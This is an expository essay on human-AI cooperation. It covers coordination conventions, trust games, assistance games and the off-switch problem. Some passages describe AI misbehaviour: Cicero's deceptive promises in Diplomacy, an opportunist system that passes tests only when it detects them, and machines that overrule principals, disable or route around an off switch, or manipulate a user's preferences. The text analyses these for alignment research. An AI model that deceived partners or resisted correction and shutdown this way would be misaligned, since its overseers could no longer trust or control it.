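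Beliefs about other people's beliefs are *nested*, and experiments suggest that people can follow at least seven levels of them. Something is *common knowledge* if everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. People often reach common knowledge in one step, for instance by making eye contact. More nesting can make cooperation harder. In a ten-round prisoner's dilemma, selfish players who reason backwards from the end will defect in the first round, but only if each knows the length of the game, knows that the other knows it, and so on for about ten levels.

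To communicate, two parties need *common ground*, the background knowledge that they share and take each other to share. Scuba divers can communicate with a few hand signals because they agreed beforehand on what each one means. Some common ground consists of *conventions*, patterns of behaviour that people follow because they expect others to follow them, such as driving on the left. A convention can be indispensable even if it is arbitrary, so an agent can't work it out from the task alone and has to know what its partners are used to.

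### Agents that could work only with themselves

Many of the best-known game-playing programs learned through self-play, practising against copies of themselves. Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019), in *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*, explained why this works for competition but not for cooperation. In a game like chess, a program that expects a perfect opponent gains when a person makes a mistake. In one of their diagrams, such a program expects to score 3 and gets 7. When the players share a score, the person's mistake hurts both of them. In the matching diagram, the program expects 8 and gets 1.

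Carroll and colleagues tested agents in a simplified version of the video game Overcooked, where two cooks put three onions in a pot, wait for the soup and serve it. Agents trained by self-play did very well with copies of themselves. To see how these agents would do with people, the researchers recorded about 16 games played by pairs of people in each of five kitchens and trained programs to imitate the players. The self-play agents scored much worse with an imitation player than with their copies. Agents that had practised with a different imitation player did much better.

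The self-play agents had formed habits that only a copy of themselves would share. In one kitchen, they used only the top pot and waited for its soup while their human partner filled the bottom one. In another, they would only walk around the counter in one direction, and kept bumping into people until the people gave way.

Sixty people then played with one kind of agent each. The agents that had practised with an imitation player did better in three kitchens and about as well as the best alternative in the other two. The advantage was smaller than in simulation, probably because people learned to work around the self-play agents' habits.

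It is less clear that the agents needed human data. Practice with a clumsy imitation player also exposes an agent to more varied situations, and that alone might help. Carroll and colleagues thought this unlikely, because agents trained with a population of different partners had the same trouble. But in *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023), an agent trained on deliberately varied conventions did well with 25 people in one of these kitchens, scoring higher than people playing with an expert human partner. So training with varied partners can partly replace human data, if the partners' conventions really differ.

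Practicing with partners who follow varied conventions doesn't prepare an agent for people with varied preferences. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) describes an agent whose practice partners had all been good at making onion soup. When a person tried to make tomato soup, the agent kept adding onions, and the mixed soups were worthless.

### Training against arbitrary conventions

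Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020), in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, looked for a way to avoid arbitrary habits without human data. *Zero-shot coordination* means working with a partner you have never practiced with. In their simplest example, two strangers each pull one of ten levers and score only if they pull the same one. Nine of the levers are worth 1 point and the tenth is worth 0.9. Two copies of an agent that train together will settle on one of the 1-point levers. But strangers have no way to agree on which, so if both choose among those nine at random, they match one time in nine and average 0.11 points. They should both pull the 0.9-point lever, because it is the only one that stands out.

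Other-play trains agents to find such choices. Let φ be a relabelling that makes no difference to the game, such as swapping two of the identical levers. Ordinary self-play maximises the score of a strategy π with its partner strategy π′. Other-play instead maximises

average over all φ of score(π, φ(π′))

Hu and colleagues applied this to Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see everyone's cards except their own and give one another a limited number of hints. In each training game, the researchers shuffled the names of the colours differently for each player. A private code such as "a yellow hint means play your newest card" then stops working, because the partner may see yellow as blue. The table shows average scores out of a maximum of 25. In the extra task, the agent predicted whether its own cards were playable.

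| Training method | With its training partner | With independently trained agents |
|---|---|---|
| Self-play | 23.97 | 2.52 |
| Self-play with other-play | 23.93 | 15.32 |
| Self-play with the extra task | 24.09 | 17.65 |
| Self-play with both | 24.06 | 22.07 |

The self-play agents played almost perfectly with their own partners but very poorly with one another. Other-play fixed much of this with almost no loss in performance. Twenty members of a board-game club then played one game with each type of bot, averaging 15.75 with the other-play bot and 9.15 with the self-play bot.

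But this self-play bot had averaged 20.99 when paired with bots that differed from it only in the random numbers used in training. Doing well with similar machines is therefore a poor guide to doing well with people, so the *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge* (2025) provides test partners trained on more than 100,000 human games of Hanabi.

Other-play also ignores labels, which people find very useful for coordinating. If the levers had numbers, two strangers might both pull number 1. Language models can read labels and have learned from a vast amount of human writing, so one might expect them to be good at using labels this way.

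### Language models with unfamiliar partners

*Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (Hayler, Chirra and colleagues, 2026) tested that expectation with nine small games. In one, Alice sees either a cat or a dog, and Bob has to guess which. A correct guess earns them 10 together, and a wrong one loses them 10. Alice can switch a light on or leave it off without penalty, or give up 5 to remove a wall so that Bob can see the animal. Either player can also end the game for a very small reward.

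If Alice and Bob had agreed on what the light meant, they would score 10 by using it. Without an agreement, suppose Bob reads the light correctly with probability *p*. Using it is then worth 10*p* − 10(1 − *p*), or 20*p* − 10, on average, while removing the wall is worth 5 for certain, so the light is better only if *p* is above 0.75. Bob can't tell from the game whether the light being on means "cat" or "dog", so Alice should remove the wall.

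Many leading models used the light anyway. Google's Gemini 3 Pro noted no inherent reason to prefer either meaning, then chose "on means cat" because cat was the first option. OpenAI's GPT-5.2, playing Bob, decided that the natural convention was "on means dog". Grok 4.1 Fast and Qwen3-Max-Thinking turned the light on regardless of which animal they saw, so it gave Bob no information. Two much smaller models, Qwen3-14B and OLMo-3-32B-Think, found the safe solution.

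Hayler and colleagues then told the models that they were playing with an identical copy. The models did worse, although this should have helped any model with a stable idea of what was natural. GPT-5.2 removed the wall about 5 per cent of the time, down from about 75 per cent, and switched the light on for both animals the rest of the time. Among newer models, more reasoning made Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 remove the wall more often, but GPT-5.6 Sol removed it far less often than GPT-5.2 had.

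The models may never have noticed that they lacked a convention, so their failures don't show that they can't reason about other minds. Giving every agent a written set of general principles for coordinating led them to choose the wall consistently. Like other-play, this approach works only if the developers agree on the principles beforehand.

*Sparks of Cooperative Reasoning* (2026) reports a more encouraging result from 17 language models playing Hanabi. When two different models played together, their score was reliably between what the weaker and stronger models each scored with a copy of themselves. There was no collapse like the one from 23.97 to 2.52. Language models probably learn many of the same conventions from human writing, and a Hanabi hint, unlike the light in the cat-and-dog game, also carries information that needs no convention.

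In longer tasks, success depends heavily on which models are paired. *GPTNT* (2026) used a game in which one player defuses a bomb with help from an expert. Success rates ranged from 6.4 to 40.9 per cent across pairs of models. When Claude Sonnet was defusing, it succeeded 39.1 per cent of the time with a copy of itself as the expert and 40.9 per cent with Gemini, but no more than 32.7 per cent with any other model. A developer who tests a model only with its own copies would not see how much its success rate varies with other partners.

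Even copies of one model tend to perform worse when they have to talk to each other. In *The Collaboration Gap* (2025), nearly every model solved mazes less well with a copy of itself than alone. *The Collaboration Tax* (2026) investigated the cause using a different task. A single model did only slightly worse when it had to combine two halves of the information than when it received one complete description. Performance fell further when two copies each held one half and had to talk. This second drop made up 80 to 86 per cent of the total loss, so most of it came from the conversation rather than the reasoning.

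### Building common ground with people

In *LVLMs and Humans Ground Differently in Referential Communication*, Zeng, Li and colleagues (2026) had pairs do a matching task over text chat. A director described 12 similar baskets, and a matcher had to pick them out of 16 and put them in the right order. Each pair did this four times with the same baskets and could send as many messages as they liked. A person or GPT-5.2 could play either role, and there were 89 pairs in all.

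Two people doing this soon form a *conceptual pact*, a temporary name that would mean nothing to anyone else. A basket that needed a long description in the first round might be "the floppy one" by the third. Human pairs became more accurate by 4 percentage points a round while using about 75 fewer words. Accuracy fell by 15.3 points a round when the AI directed a person, and by 5.3 points a round in pairs of AIs. It showed no clear change when a person directed the AI.

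When the AI directed a person, its word counts fell about as fast as those of human directors, but it reused less and less of its earlier wording. That may be what went wrong, since short names help only if they stay the same. The prompt had told the model to be concise, but that probably doesn't fully explain the shortening, because the model barely shortened its descriptions when the matcher was another AI. Zeng and colleagues had also switched off the model's extended reasoning to keep its replies quick, so the model might do better with it on.

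Common ground also needs repair when the parties misunderstand each other. In *A Benchmark to Assess Common Ground in Human-AI Collaboration* (2026), a person gave instructions to an AI worker, and both sides asked and explained less when the person couldn't see what the worker saw. The AI often failed to clarify even when asked, or kept its old assumption after the person had corrected it, and people seem to have stopped trying. *PARLEY* (2026) found similar failures between AI agents, including one that submitted "pink flip-flop" as a missing item, learned that this was wrong, and submitted it again.

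In all these tasks, the partners wanted the same result. So even an AI system with perfectly aligned aims can fail people if it can't build common ground with them. *The Collaboration Gap in Human-AI Work* (2026) points out that common ground isn't something partners simply have or lack, and these experiments suggest that maintaining it is a separate skill.

### How sure one has to be

Here, trusting someone means being willing to depend on them when they could harm you. Suppose Rosa owns a farm next to one run by an AI system. If they dig an irrigation channel together, each gets a payoff of 4. Either can instead rely on their own well and get 3. Whoever digs alone gets 0. Game theorists call this a *stag hunt*, after hunters who can catch a stag only together but can each catch a hare alone. Dube's two stag hunters had the same payoffs.

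| | The system digs | The system stays at home |
|---|---|---|
| **Rosa digs** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| **Rosa stays at home** | 3, 0 | 3, 3 |

Unlike in a prisoner's dilemma, neither party can gain by staying at home when the other digs, since digging together is worth 4 to each and staying at home is worth 3. Digging together is a Nash equilibrium, but so is both staying at home. If Rosa thinks the system will dig with probability *p*, digging has an expected value of 4*p* for her, so she should dig only if *p* is above 0.75. The system faces the same calculation about her. Each therefore has to judge what the other expects, and mutual doubt can keep both at home even though both want the channel.

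Talking can help Rosa and the system cooperate. If the system says it will dig and Rosa believes it, she will dig, and then the system does best by keeping its word. It would gain nothing by lying, because it gets 3 from staying at home whether or not she digs. Now suppose some water from Rosa's half of the channel would reach the system's fields, so that it got 3.5 by staying at home while she dug. It would still rather dig with her, but it would want her to dig whether or not it planned to dig too, so she could learn nothing about its plans from its promise.

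If words aren't enough, Rosa needs another reason to be confident. She might know that the system gains by digging or that it cares about her, or she might be able to check on it or bind it.

### Trusting a partner's incentives

The evidence that incentives influence AI systems is fairly good. Calvano and colleagues' pricing programs stopped cooperating when the future mattered too little to them, and a small bonus for sharing information nearly tripled o3's output in Yadav and colleagues' experiment. Singh, Radhakrishna and Gulwani (2025), in *Collaboration and Conflict between Humans and Language Models*, found that models playing a repeated prisoner's dilemma tended to settle into cooperation with cooperative opponents and to defect against hostile ones. (They also compared the models with people, but they had only ten participants, and their text and their table disagree about whether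 people or models cooperated more after an opponent changed strategy.)

Incentives are not a sound basis for trust when they can change or when the partner can break its word unnoticed, as in the case of the factory with its own power station. They also fail if the partner doesn't respond to them sensibly. Even with the bonus, o3 completed fewer than half the tasks it could have. Rosa might be right that her neighbour would gain by digging and still end up digging alone, because the system had misjudged what she would do.

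### Checking a partner, or binding it

Rosa could reduce her risk if she and the system each put down a deposit of 2. A party who stays at home while the other digs forfeits their deposit to the digger. Digging is then worth 4*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or 2 + 2*p*, and staying at home is worth 3 − 2*p*, so digging is better when *p* is above 0.25. With deposits of 3, digging is at least as good whatever the other does, so neither party needs to trust the other, though both need to trust whoever holds the deposits.

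A deposit is one way to make a *credible commitment*, a promise that others have reason to believe because whoever makes it can't break it or would lose something by doing so. Dafoe and colleagues describe several others, including contracts, a trusted third party, and hardware that restricts what a machine can do. A commitment may be *unconditional*, like irreversibly starting to dig, or *conditional*, like agreeing to dig if and only if the other does. Conditional commitments are more useful but harder to arrange, because somebody has to establish whether the condition holds. Tamper-proof recordings might do that for a machine, as they could for a self-driving car after a crash.

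In *MPAC*, Qian, Fang and Li (2026) built a system of this kind for AI agents that work for different principals. Suppose Alice's coding agent wants to fix a bug in a file that Bob's agent is about to reorganise. Neither person can give orders to the other's agent. Under the stricter of the system's two sets of rules, each agent must first declare what it intends to do and which files it will touch. A coordinating program looks for overlaps, the agents state their positions, and a person can settle the dispute. The system records every action under the name of the principal responsible, so each side can check afterwards who did what.

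In a test with three agents reviewing code, the system cut coordination time from about 69 seconds to 3, compared with a process in which a person mediated between agents taking turns. Qian and colleagues also ran 66 tests of whether an agent could get round the rules. This is good evidence that such checks can be fast. It is weaker evidence that they would protect Bob from an agent that followed every rule, declared a harmless repair, and slipped in a flaw he couldn't recognise. People can verify only what they can observe and understand, and a very capable agent may do a good deal that they can't verify.

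### Programs that read each other's code

The most ambitious form of verification is to inspect how a partner makes its decisions. In 2004, the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz introduced *program equilibrium*, in which each player submits a program that can read the other player's program before it moves. In the loading-bay game, Northway might submit this one:

*If Southgate's program is identical to this one, cooperate. Otherwise, defect.*

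If Southgate submits the same program as Northway, both firms cooperate and each make 3. If Southgate submits anything else, Northway's program defects, and Southgate makes at most 1. Neither firm gains by switching, so mutual cooperation is an equilibrium even in a single round.

This design is fragile, because one extra space in the text would make both programs defect. Later designs depend on what the other program does instead of how it is written. In one version of a design Caspar Oesterheld proposed in 2019, the program cooperates unconditionally one time in ten. Otherwise it simulates the other program playing against it and copies that program's move. If both firms use it, each simulation may contain another, but the chain stops after about ten runs on average and always ends in cooperation. A program that always defected against it would make 5 a tenth of the time and 1 otherwise,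 an average of 1.4 instead of the 3 it would make by cooperating.

Neural networks don't fit this scheme well. A language model's "code" is mostly billions of numbers, and nobody can yet read them and prove what the model will do in a negotiation. Checking that two models are identical is easy, but rival firms rarely use identical models, and two copies may act differently if given different instructions. Simulation looks more promising, but a firm that let others run its model would also let them search for messages that fool it. The model might also detect that it was in a simulation and behave better than usual. The other side would also need proof of which model was running in the real negotiation, because the owner could replace a model after it passed inspection.

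A language model could instead write a short program to act for it, as some of Hayler and colleagues' agents did in their small games. The other side could then read the program and rely on it, as long as the model couldn't override it later. This might work for sharing a loading bay, but it is harder to see how it would work for jobs like drafting a contract, where people want an AI system because nobody can write down the rules in advance.

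### Relying on shared values

If the farm system cares about Rosa, she has less need to check on it, but they still need to understand each other. Suppose each party wants the highest total for the two of them. The total is 8 if both dig, 6 if both stay at home, and 3 if only one digs. If *p* is the probability that the other party digs, digging is now worth 8*p* + 3(1 − *p*) and staying at home is worth 3*p* + 6(1 − *p*), so digging is better if *p* is above 0.375. Caring fully about each other halves the confidence they need to dig, but both will still stay at home if each is nearly sure that the other will.

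It also matters that the values are shared and not just understood. McKinlay, De Vos and colleagues (2025) say in *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment*, a review of 172 articles, that a mutual understanding of values lets people cooperate despite different backgrounds and interests. That is true of people who would keep a fair bargain anyway, but a swindler may understand his victim's values perfectly and still cheat him.

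There is little direct evidence that AI systems cooperate out of concern for others. Claude Opus 4.6's cooperation in the last rounds of Affonso's games, for instance, could have been habit. Such evidence is hard to get because a system that cares about others and one that is waiting for a better opportunity may behave identically for years.

Suppose Rosa thinks her neighbour, an AI system, is equally likely to be loyal or an opportunist that will let her down when doing so benefits it. Either kind would keep small promises, so even after a hundred kept promises she should still give each possibility a probability of 0.5. She needs a test that an opportunist would probably fail, such as a chance to cheat when it believes nobody is watching. If a loyal system always passes and an opportunist passes with probability *x*, a pass raises the probability of loyalty to 1/(1 + *x*), which exceeds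 0.75 only if *x* is below ⅓. If the opportunist recognised such tests 60 per cent of the time, behaved well when it did and cheated otherwise, a pass would raise the probability only to 0.625. Being able to examine the system's goals from the inside would help a great deal.

An AI system's values can also lead it to fail Rosa in ways that no test of loyalty would detect. The system may care about her but be wrong about what is good for her, or it may care more about its own principal. Further training may change its values after she has come to rely on it.

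### Being trusted and being trustworthy

An AI system is *trusted* if people are willing to depend on it, and *trustworthy* if it would not let them down. A system can be one without the other. If the farm system digs 60 per cent of the time but Rosa thinks the figure is 90 because of its pleasant manner, she digs and averages 2.4, which is 0.6 less than the 3 she could have had at home. If it digs 90 per cent of the time and she thinks the figure is 60, she stays at home and gets 3, which is 0.6 less than the 3.6 she would have averaged by digging.

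Rosa needs her confidence in the system to match its real reliability, so more trust is not always better. A company that measures success by how much people trust its assistant could improve its figures by making the assistant more reliable or, usually more easily, by making it sound more certain. If the assistant said "I may have misread which fields you meant," people would trust it somewhat less, even though the admission would make it more trustworthy.

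### Cicero and the two uses of understanding

In the board game Diplomacy, seven players negotiate in private and then all move at once, and nothing obliges them to keep their promises. In November 2022, researchers at Meta reported in *Science* that their AI agent, Cicero, had played 40 games with people in an anonymous online league. It scored more than twice the human average and ranked in the top 10% of players who had played more than one game.

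Self-play alone would have taught Cicero to negotiate with its copies, so the researchers also trained it on records of human games. Cicero used the board and the conversation so far to predict what each player would do. It then chose a move that would do well against those predictions without straying too far from how people play. A language model wrote messages that fitted the planned moves, and filters removed those that made no sense or would damage Cicero's position, for instance by telling a rival about an attack. As people replied, Cicero revised its predictions and plan.

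Meta's researchers described Cicero as largely honest because its messages were meant to match its plans at the time. One of them said it was designed never to backstab intentionally. But Cicero could change its plans after sending a message, so it could promise a player support, find a better move, and then attack that player.

*AI Deception*, a survey by Peter Park, Simon Goldstein and colleagues first released in 2023, argues that Cicero deceived other players. In one game of Diplomacy, Cicero was playing France and agreed with Germany to invade the North Sea. It told England that it would defend England if anyone moved there, then told Germany that England had been fooled. The survey counts any systematic creation of false beliefs as deception if it serves some end other than the truth, regardless of what happens inside the system.

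Park and colleagues have the better case on this example. A change of plan can't explain a promise that contradicted an agreement Cicero had already made. The link between messages and plans may have been too loose to prevent the contradiction, since it covered the moves Cicero expected to make but not everything it might say about hypothetical attacks, but the cause made no difference to England. Meta's defence shows at most that each message was sincere when sent, and a partner who has to act on a promise needs it to remain true.

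*More Victories, Less Cooperation*, a 2024 study by Wichayaporn Wongkamjan and colleagues, ran about two dozen games of Diplomacy between Cicero and people. It found that Cicero won mainly through good tactics and was rather poor at persuading and deceiving. Diplomacy players also know that lying is part of the game.

Cicero shows that the same ability can support both cooperation and betrayal. By predicting what England would do, it could find a plan that suited both countries or recognize when England was open to attack. Better theory of mind would have made it better at both. The setting also gave England little reason to trust Cicero. The league was anonymous, so breaking a promise did Cicero little harm in later games, and England could neither see its messages to Germany nor enforce its promises. Under those conditions, England would have needed a partner that cared whether its promises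 were true.

### Where trust depends on values

Rosa can rely on the farm system for many things without knowing what it values. If they have agreed to dig 50 metres each by Friday, she can measure the trench, and a large enough deposit gives the system a reason to finish. The same is true of any task where people can state what they want, check whether they got it, and penalise failure enough to deter it. Much ordinary business between strangers works this way. Such trust still requires competence and common ground, because a system that dug along the wrong hedge would fail her however strong its incentives were.

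But suppose a drought leaves the channel with half the expected water, and Rosa's contract with the AI system doesn't say how to share it. The system has to decide while Rosa is asleep. If it can also divert water without leaving a trace, or has bought a pump and no longer needs the channel, its incentives and her checks will do little to protect her. Her crops then depend on whether the system gives her interests any weight.

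An AI system that understands a person closely also needs aligned values. An assistant that knows what the person it works for fears, whom she believes and when she is tired can explain things to her better, but it can also mislead her more easily. She might catch a false statement, but she can hardly check every choice it makes about what to mention and when. Some audits would help, but beyond what they catch, she has to rely on the assistant having the goal of giving her an accurate picture.

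## Learning a person's values as a cooperative game

An assistant that wants to give its principal an accurate picture still has to learn what matters to her. She can't give it a complete list, so she can only teach it through examples, instructions and corrections as they go along. Researchers have treated alignment as a problem of cooperation by modelling this process as an *assistance game*, in which a person and a machine share one payoff but only the person knows at the start what that payoff depends on.

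### The parts of the game

In ordinary reinforcement learning, a machine receives a reward and learns how to behave. In *inverse reinforcement learning*, it watches a person and infers what reward they are pursuing. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, found two flaws in trying to align a machine by having it learn a person's reward and then pursue it. A robot that watched its owner make coffee every morning and adopted her reward would try to get coffee for itself, when it should be helping her get coffee. The method also assumes that she acts as efficiently as she would if nobody were watching. If she wanted the robot to learn, she would slow down, explain the steps and show it where she keeps the spare coffee.

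Their alternative is a game between a human and a machine, with these parts:

- a state of the world, *s*, which both players can see
- one set of actions for the human, *a*, and another for the machine, *b*
- a rule that gives the chance of each next state, given the current state and both actions
- a parameter, θ, which describes what the human wants, never changes, and is visible only to her
- a reward, R(*s*, *a*, *b*; θ), which both players receive
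- a starting belief about *s* and θ, which both players know
- a discount factor, which sets how much later rewards count

In each round, both players see the state, choose their actions and see what the other did. The machine gets no running score to consult, so it has to learn about θ from the human's actions. It does this with Bayes' rule:

new belief in θ ∝ old belief in θ × chance that she would act this way if θ were true

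(The sign ∝ means "is proportional to". The machine rescales its beliefs so that they add up to 1.)

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that the machine can play optimally while tracking only the current state and its belief about θ. That makes the game much easier to solve than most games with hidden information, though it is still hard when there are many states or many possible values of θ.

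Alan Fern and colleagues had described a similar problem in 2014, but they treated the human as part of the machine's surroundings. When the human is a player instead, she has a reason to think about what the machine will learn from her.

### Why it pays to teach

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues illustrate this with a woman and a robot who make office supplies. A paperclip is worth θ to her and a staple is worth 1 − θ, where θ is between 0 and 1. She goes first and can make two paperclips, two staples or one of each. The robot then makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples or 50 of each. It initially considers every value of θ equally likely.

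Suppose θ is 0.49, so she slightly prefers staples. If she ignores the robot and makes what she likes best, she makes two staples. The robot can infer only that θ is below 0.5. Its best choice is to act on the average of the remaining values, 0.25, so it makes 90 staples. If she instead makes one of each, the robot infers that θ is about 0.5 and makes 50 of each.

| What she makes | Worth now | What the robot makes | Worth later | Total |
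|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two staples | 1.02 | 90 staples | 45.9 | 46.92 |
| One of each | 1 | 50 of each | 50 | 51 |

She gives up 0.02 now to gain 4.1 later. In general, making one of each gives a total of 51, while making two of her favourite gives 92 times θ or 92 times 1 − θ, whichever is larger. So she should make one of each whenever θ is between 41/92 and 51/92, or roughly 0.45 and 0.55. She teaches and the robot learns because they share a reward, without either being told to.

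Teaching raises the average total across all values of θ only from 69 to about 69.3, so the example shows that teaching can help but not that it usually helps much. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also simulated a person steering a robot around a grid to show it which areas were valuable. A person who acted only for immediate reward went straight to the best spot and stayed there, so the robot learned little about anywhere else. A simulated teacher also visited the other good area. Over 500 randomly chosen sets of preferences, the robot did significantly better after the teacher's demonstrations.

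Some evidence suggests that people do teach in this way. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) reports an experiment in which people prepared recipes with a robot that had to work out which recipe they wanted. They succeeded more often with a robot designed to treat their choices as teaching than with one that used ordinary inverse reinforcement learning. Many said they had behaved much the same with both robots, and one had chosen her ingredients to rule out the wrong recipes as quickly as possible. The first robot's advantage seems to have come from better interpreting what people were already doing.

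However, the optimal strategies are those the two players would choose if they could agree in advance. Without such an agreement, a robot that expects teaching may mistake a person's habit for a lesson, so the two need common ground here too.

### Letting a person switch the machine off

A machine with a fixed goal has a reason to stop people from switching it off, because it can't achieve the goal once it is off. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, asked whether a machine that was unsure of its goal would behave differently. Their machine can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for a human to either allow it or switch the machine off.

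Suppose an assistant is deciding whether to sell its principal's old car. It estimates a 0.8 chance that she would be glad to be rid of the car, making the sale worth 10 to her, and a 0.2 chance that she is attached to it, making the sale worth −20. Selling without asking has an expected value of 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 20 = 4. If the assistant waits for her decision and she never makes mistakes, she will allow a good sale and stop a bad one, so waiting has an expected value of 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 0 = 8. The assistant's goal is to do what is best for her, so it waits.

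Waiting is valuable only because her decision depends on what she wants. If she stopped one proposal in five at random, waiting would be worth 0.8 × 4 = 3.2, and the assistant would do better to sell the car at once. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues measure the incentive to wait as

Δ = average of π(U) × U − the larger of (average of U) and 0

Here U is the action's value to the human, π(U) is the chance that she allows it, and the averages are over the machine's beliefs about U. If she is perfectly rational, Δ is never negative, and it is positive whenever the machine assigns some probability to U being above zero and some to U being below zero.

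Now suppose she makes the wrong decision with probability *q*, whether the sale is good or bad. Waiting is then worth

0.8 × 10 × (1 − *q*) − 0.2 × 20 × *q* = 8 − 12*q*

This is more than 4 only if *q* is below one third. If she errs more often than that, an assistant whose only goal is her welfare will sell the car without asking. This is sometimes the right result, as in Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' example of a self-driving car that is taking a toddler to preschool and should not offer the toddler an off switch.

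People usually make fewer mistakes when more is at stake. To represent this, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues set the chance that she allows an action at 1/(1 + e^(−U/β)), where a larger β means more mistakes. If β is 10, she refuses a good sale 27 per cent of the time and allows a bad one 12 per cent of the time. Waiting is then worth about 5.4, so the assistant still asks. If the machine's beliefs about U also follow a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², the incentive becomes

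Δ = σ² × (average sensitivity of her decision to U) − |μ| × (chance that she overrules the machine's best guess)

So the machine has more reason to wait when it is less certain and when her decisions depend more closely on what is good for her. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the analysis to any beliefs and any pattern of human error and finds that the machine's choice depends on just five statistics.

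### When the machine becomes confident

The incentive to wait shrinks as the assistant learns. Let *p* be its probability that she would be glad to sell the car. The same calculation shows that waiting beats acting when

*q* < 2(1 − *p*)/(2 − *p*)

At *p* = 0.8, this gives one third, as before. At *p* = 0.99, it gives about 0.02, so the assistant will overrule a woman even if she is wrong only 3 per cent of the time. Even if she were never wrong, waiting would now gain only 0.2, and a slight loss from delay would cancel that gain.

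An assistant that acts without asking is reassuring only if its confidence about what the person wants is justified. A defender can argue that a good assistant should behave this way when it has excellent evidence, because asking her would mostly give her a chance to make a mistake. But people want an off switch mainly for cases where a machine is confident and wrong, and in those cases its confidence leads it to ignore the switch.

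Designers could make the machine less certain than its evidence warrants. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found in simulation that this made the machine more likely to wait but less useful, especially when it had many actions to choose from. They also acknowledge that in their game, the machine can learn only from the human's decision. If the assistant could learn about her attachment to the car from her diary, it might disable the switch, read the diary and then decide for itself.

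### When the machine misunderstands people's mistakes

Using Bayes' rule to infer what a person wants requires a model of how likely she is to act in a certain way, given what she wants. Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, point out that the standard models are far simpler than real human behaviour. One assumes that people always choose the best action, and another that they choose better actions more often.

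Suppose an assistant is learning whether a man would rather have an apple or a biscuit after dinner. It assumes that he picks what he really wants 90 per cent of the time. In fact, he wants to eat apples but gives in to temptation on 70 per cent of evenings. Over ten evenings, he eats seven biscuits and three apples. Each biscuit multiplies the assistant's odds that he wants biscuits by 9, and each apple divides them by 9. If it started at even odds, it is now more than 99.9 per cent sure that he wants biscuits.

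An assistant that knew about the temptation would consider two possibilities. He might want apples but give in 70 per cent of the time, or he might want biscuits and eat them 90 per cent of the time. The record is about 4.6 times as likely if he wants apples, so this assistant would be roughly 82 per cent sure that he does. The first assistant drew the opposite conclusion from the same ten evenings, and more evenings like these would make it even more certain that he wants biscuits.

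The mistake also affects how the assistant responds to its off switch. If the man then tried to stop it from ordering more biscuits, it would probably treat the attempt as one of his occasional errors.

Some wrong assumptions do less damage than this. Skalse and Abate work out exactly how far people can depart from each standard model before a machine draws faulty conclusions about what they want. A later paper, *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024), analyzes when the machine's conclusion will at least stay within a set distance of the truth. Designers can learn from such results how accurate their model of people has to be, but they still have to find one that is accurate enough. The man's choices alone can't show which model that is, since a weak-willed apple lover and a careless biscuit lover may eat much the same things.

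### When the truth is not among the possibilities

A machine can never learn that something is true if it starts by giving it a probability of zero, because Bayes' rule keeps that probability at zero whatever the evidence. For example, an assistant that was sure selling the car was worth either 2 or 10 would never have a reason to let its principal stop the sale.

*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) gives an example of a programming error. A machine can take a safe action worth 1 or a risky one worth 2 − 52θ, where θ is equally likely to be 0 or 1, so the risky action is worth either 2 or −50. There is a 10 per cent chance that a programmer has typed a plus instead of the minus. If so, the machine believes that the risky action is worth either 2 or 54, and prefers it whatever θ is. If the human orders the machine to do something else, it treats the order as evidence about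 θ, which cannot change its preference.

The error coincides with θ = 1 in 5 per cent of cases. The human loses 50 in each of these, or 2.5 on average over all cases, which is more than the human can gain from all the other cases together. An off switch that the machine may ignore doesn't help, because the faulty machine calculates an expected payoff of at least 2 from carrying on and 0 from shutting down.

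Carey then considers a machine whose designers have forced it to shut down on command. The human can now order the safe action and, if the machine disobeys, shut it down. The human gets 1 when there is no error and 0 when there is, an average of 0.9. But if the faulty machine can reach its goal by a route where the switch doesn't work, it will take that route. Offering a large reward for shutting down would make even a machine without the error shut down when it should be working. If the reward exactly equals what the machine would lose by shutting down, the outcome depends on trivial matters, such as whether the machine could find another use for the switch's parts.

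*Should Robots be Obedient?* (2017), by Smitha Milli and colleagues, proposes a possible safeguard. The machine obeys every order for a trial period and checks whether its model would have predicted those orders. If the model did badly, the machine keeps obeying permanently. This could catch the assistant that misunderstood the biscuits. Carey replies that the safeguard fails if the machine can't tell two actions apart. Suppose a person always chooses a good action, but the machine records good and bad actions as the same. Its predictions will look perfect, and after the trial it may choose the bad action every time.

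Carey recommends a small shutdown module that is simple enough for people to verify and works even if the rest of the program contains serious errors. Carey thinks it could work alongside a machine that learns values, provided the machine has no incentive to damage or avoid it. This combination seems right, because uncertainty about values gives a machine a reason to listen when its designers have roughly anticipated what might be wrong, and people need another protection in case the designers have not.

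### Preferences that the machine can change

In an assistance game, the human knows θ, and θ never changes. Real people's values do change, and a machine that talks to them every day can influence how. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) examines this problem. Its co-authors include Anca Dragan and Stuart Russell, who also helped propose the original game.

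In one of their examples, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories or leave him alone. Bob hates the idea of seeing them, so the first one counts as −100. But seeing it turns him into a conspiracy theorist, who values each further one at 100. Suppose the system tries to maximise Bob's total satisfaction, measured at each moment by the values he holds then. Three rounds of conspiracy theories score −100 + 100 + 100 = 100, so a system that plans at least three rounds ahead does best by converting him.

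Going by what Bob wanted at the start also carries risks. If he was already a conspiracy theorist when the system learned his preferences, it would keep him one, even if he later had doubts. Carroll and colleagues also describe Derek, who wants above all to be a poet but would hate the life. A system that followed his original ambition would push him into that life and keep him there.

They compare eight ways of deciding which preferences should count, and find a problem with each.

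| Which preferences count | What can go wrong |
|---|---|
| Those the person has at each moment | The machine may gain by changing them |
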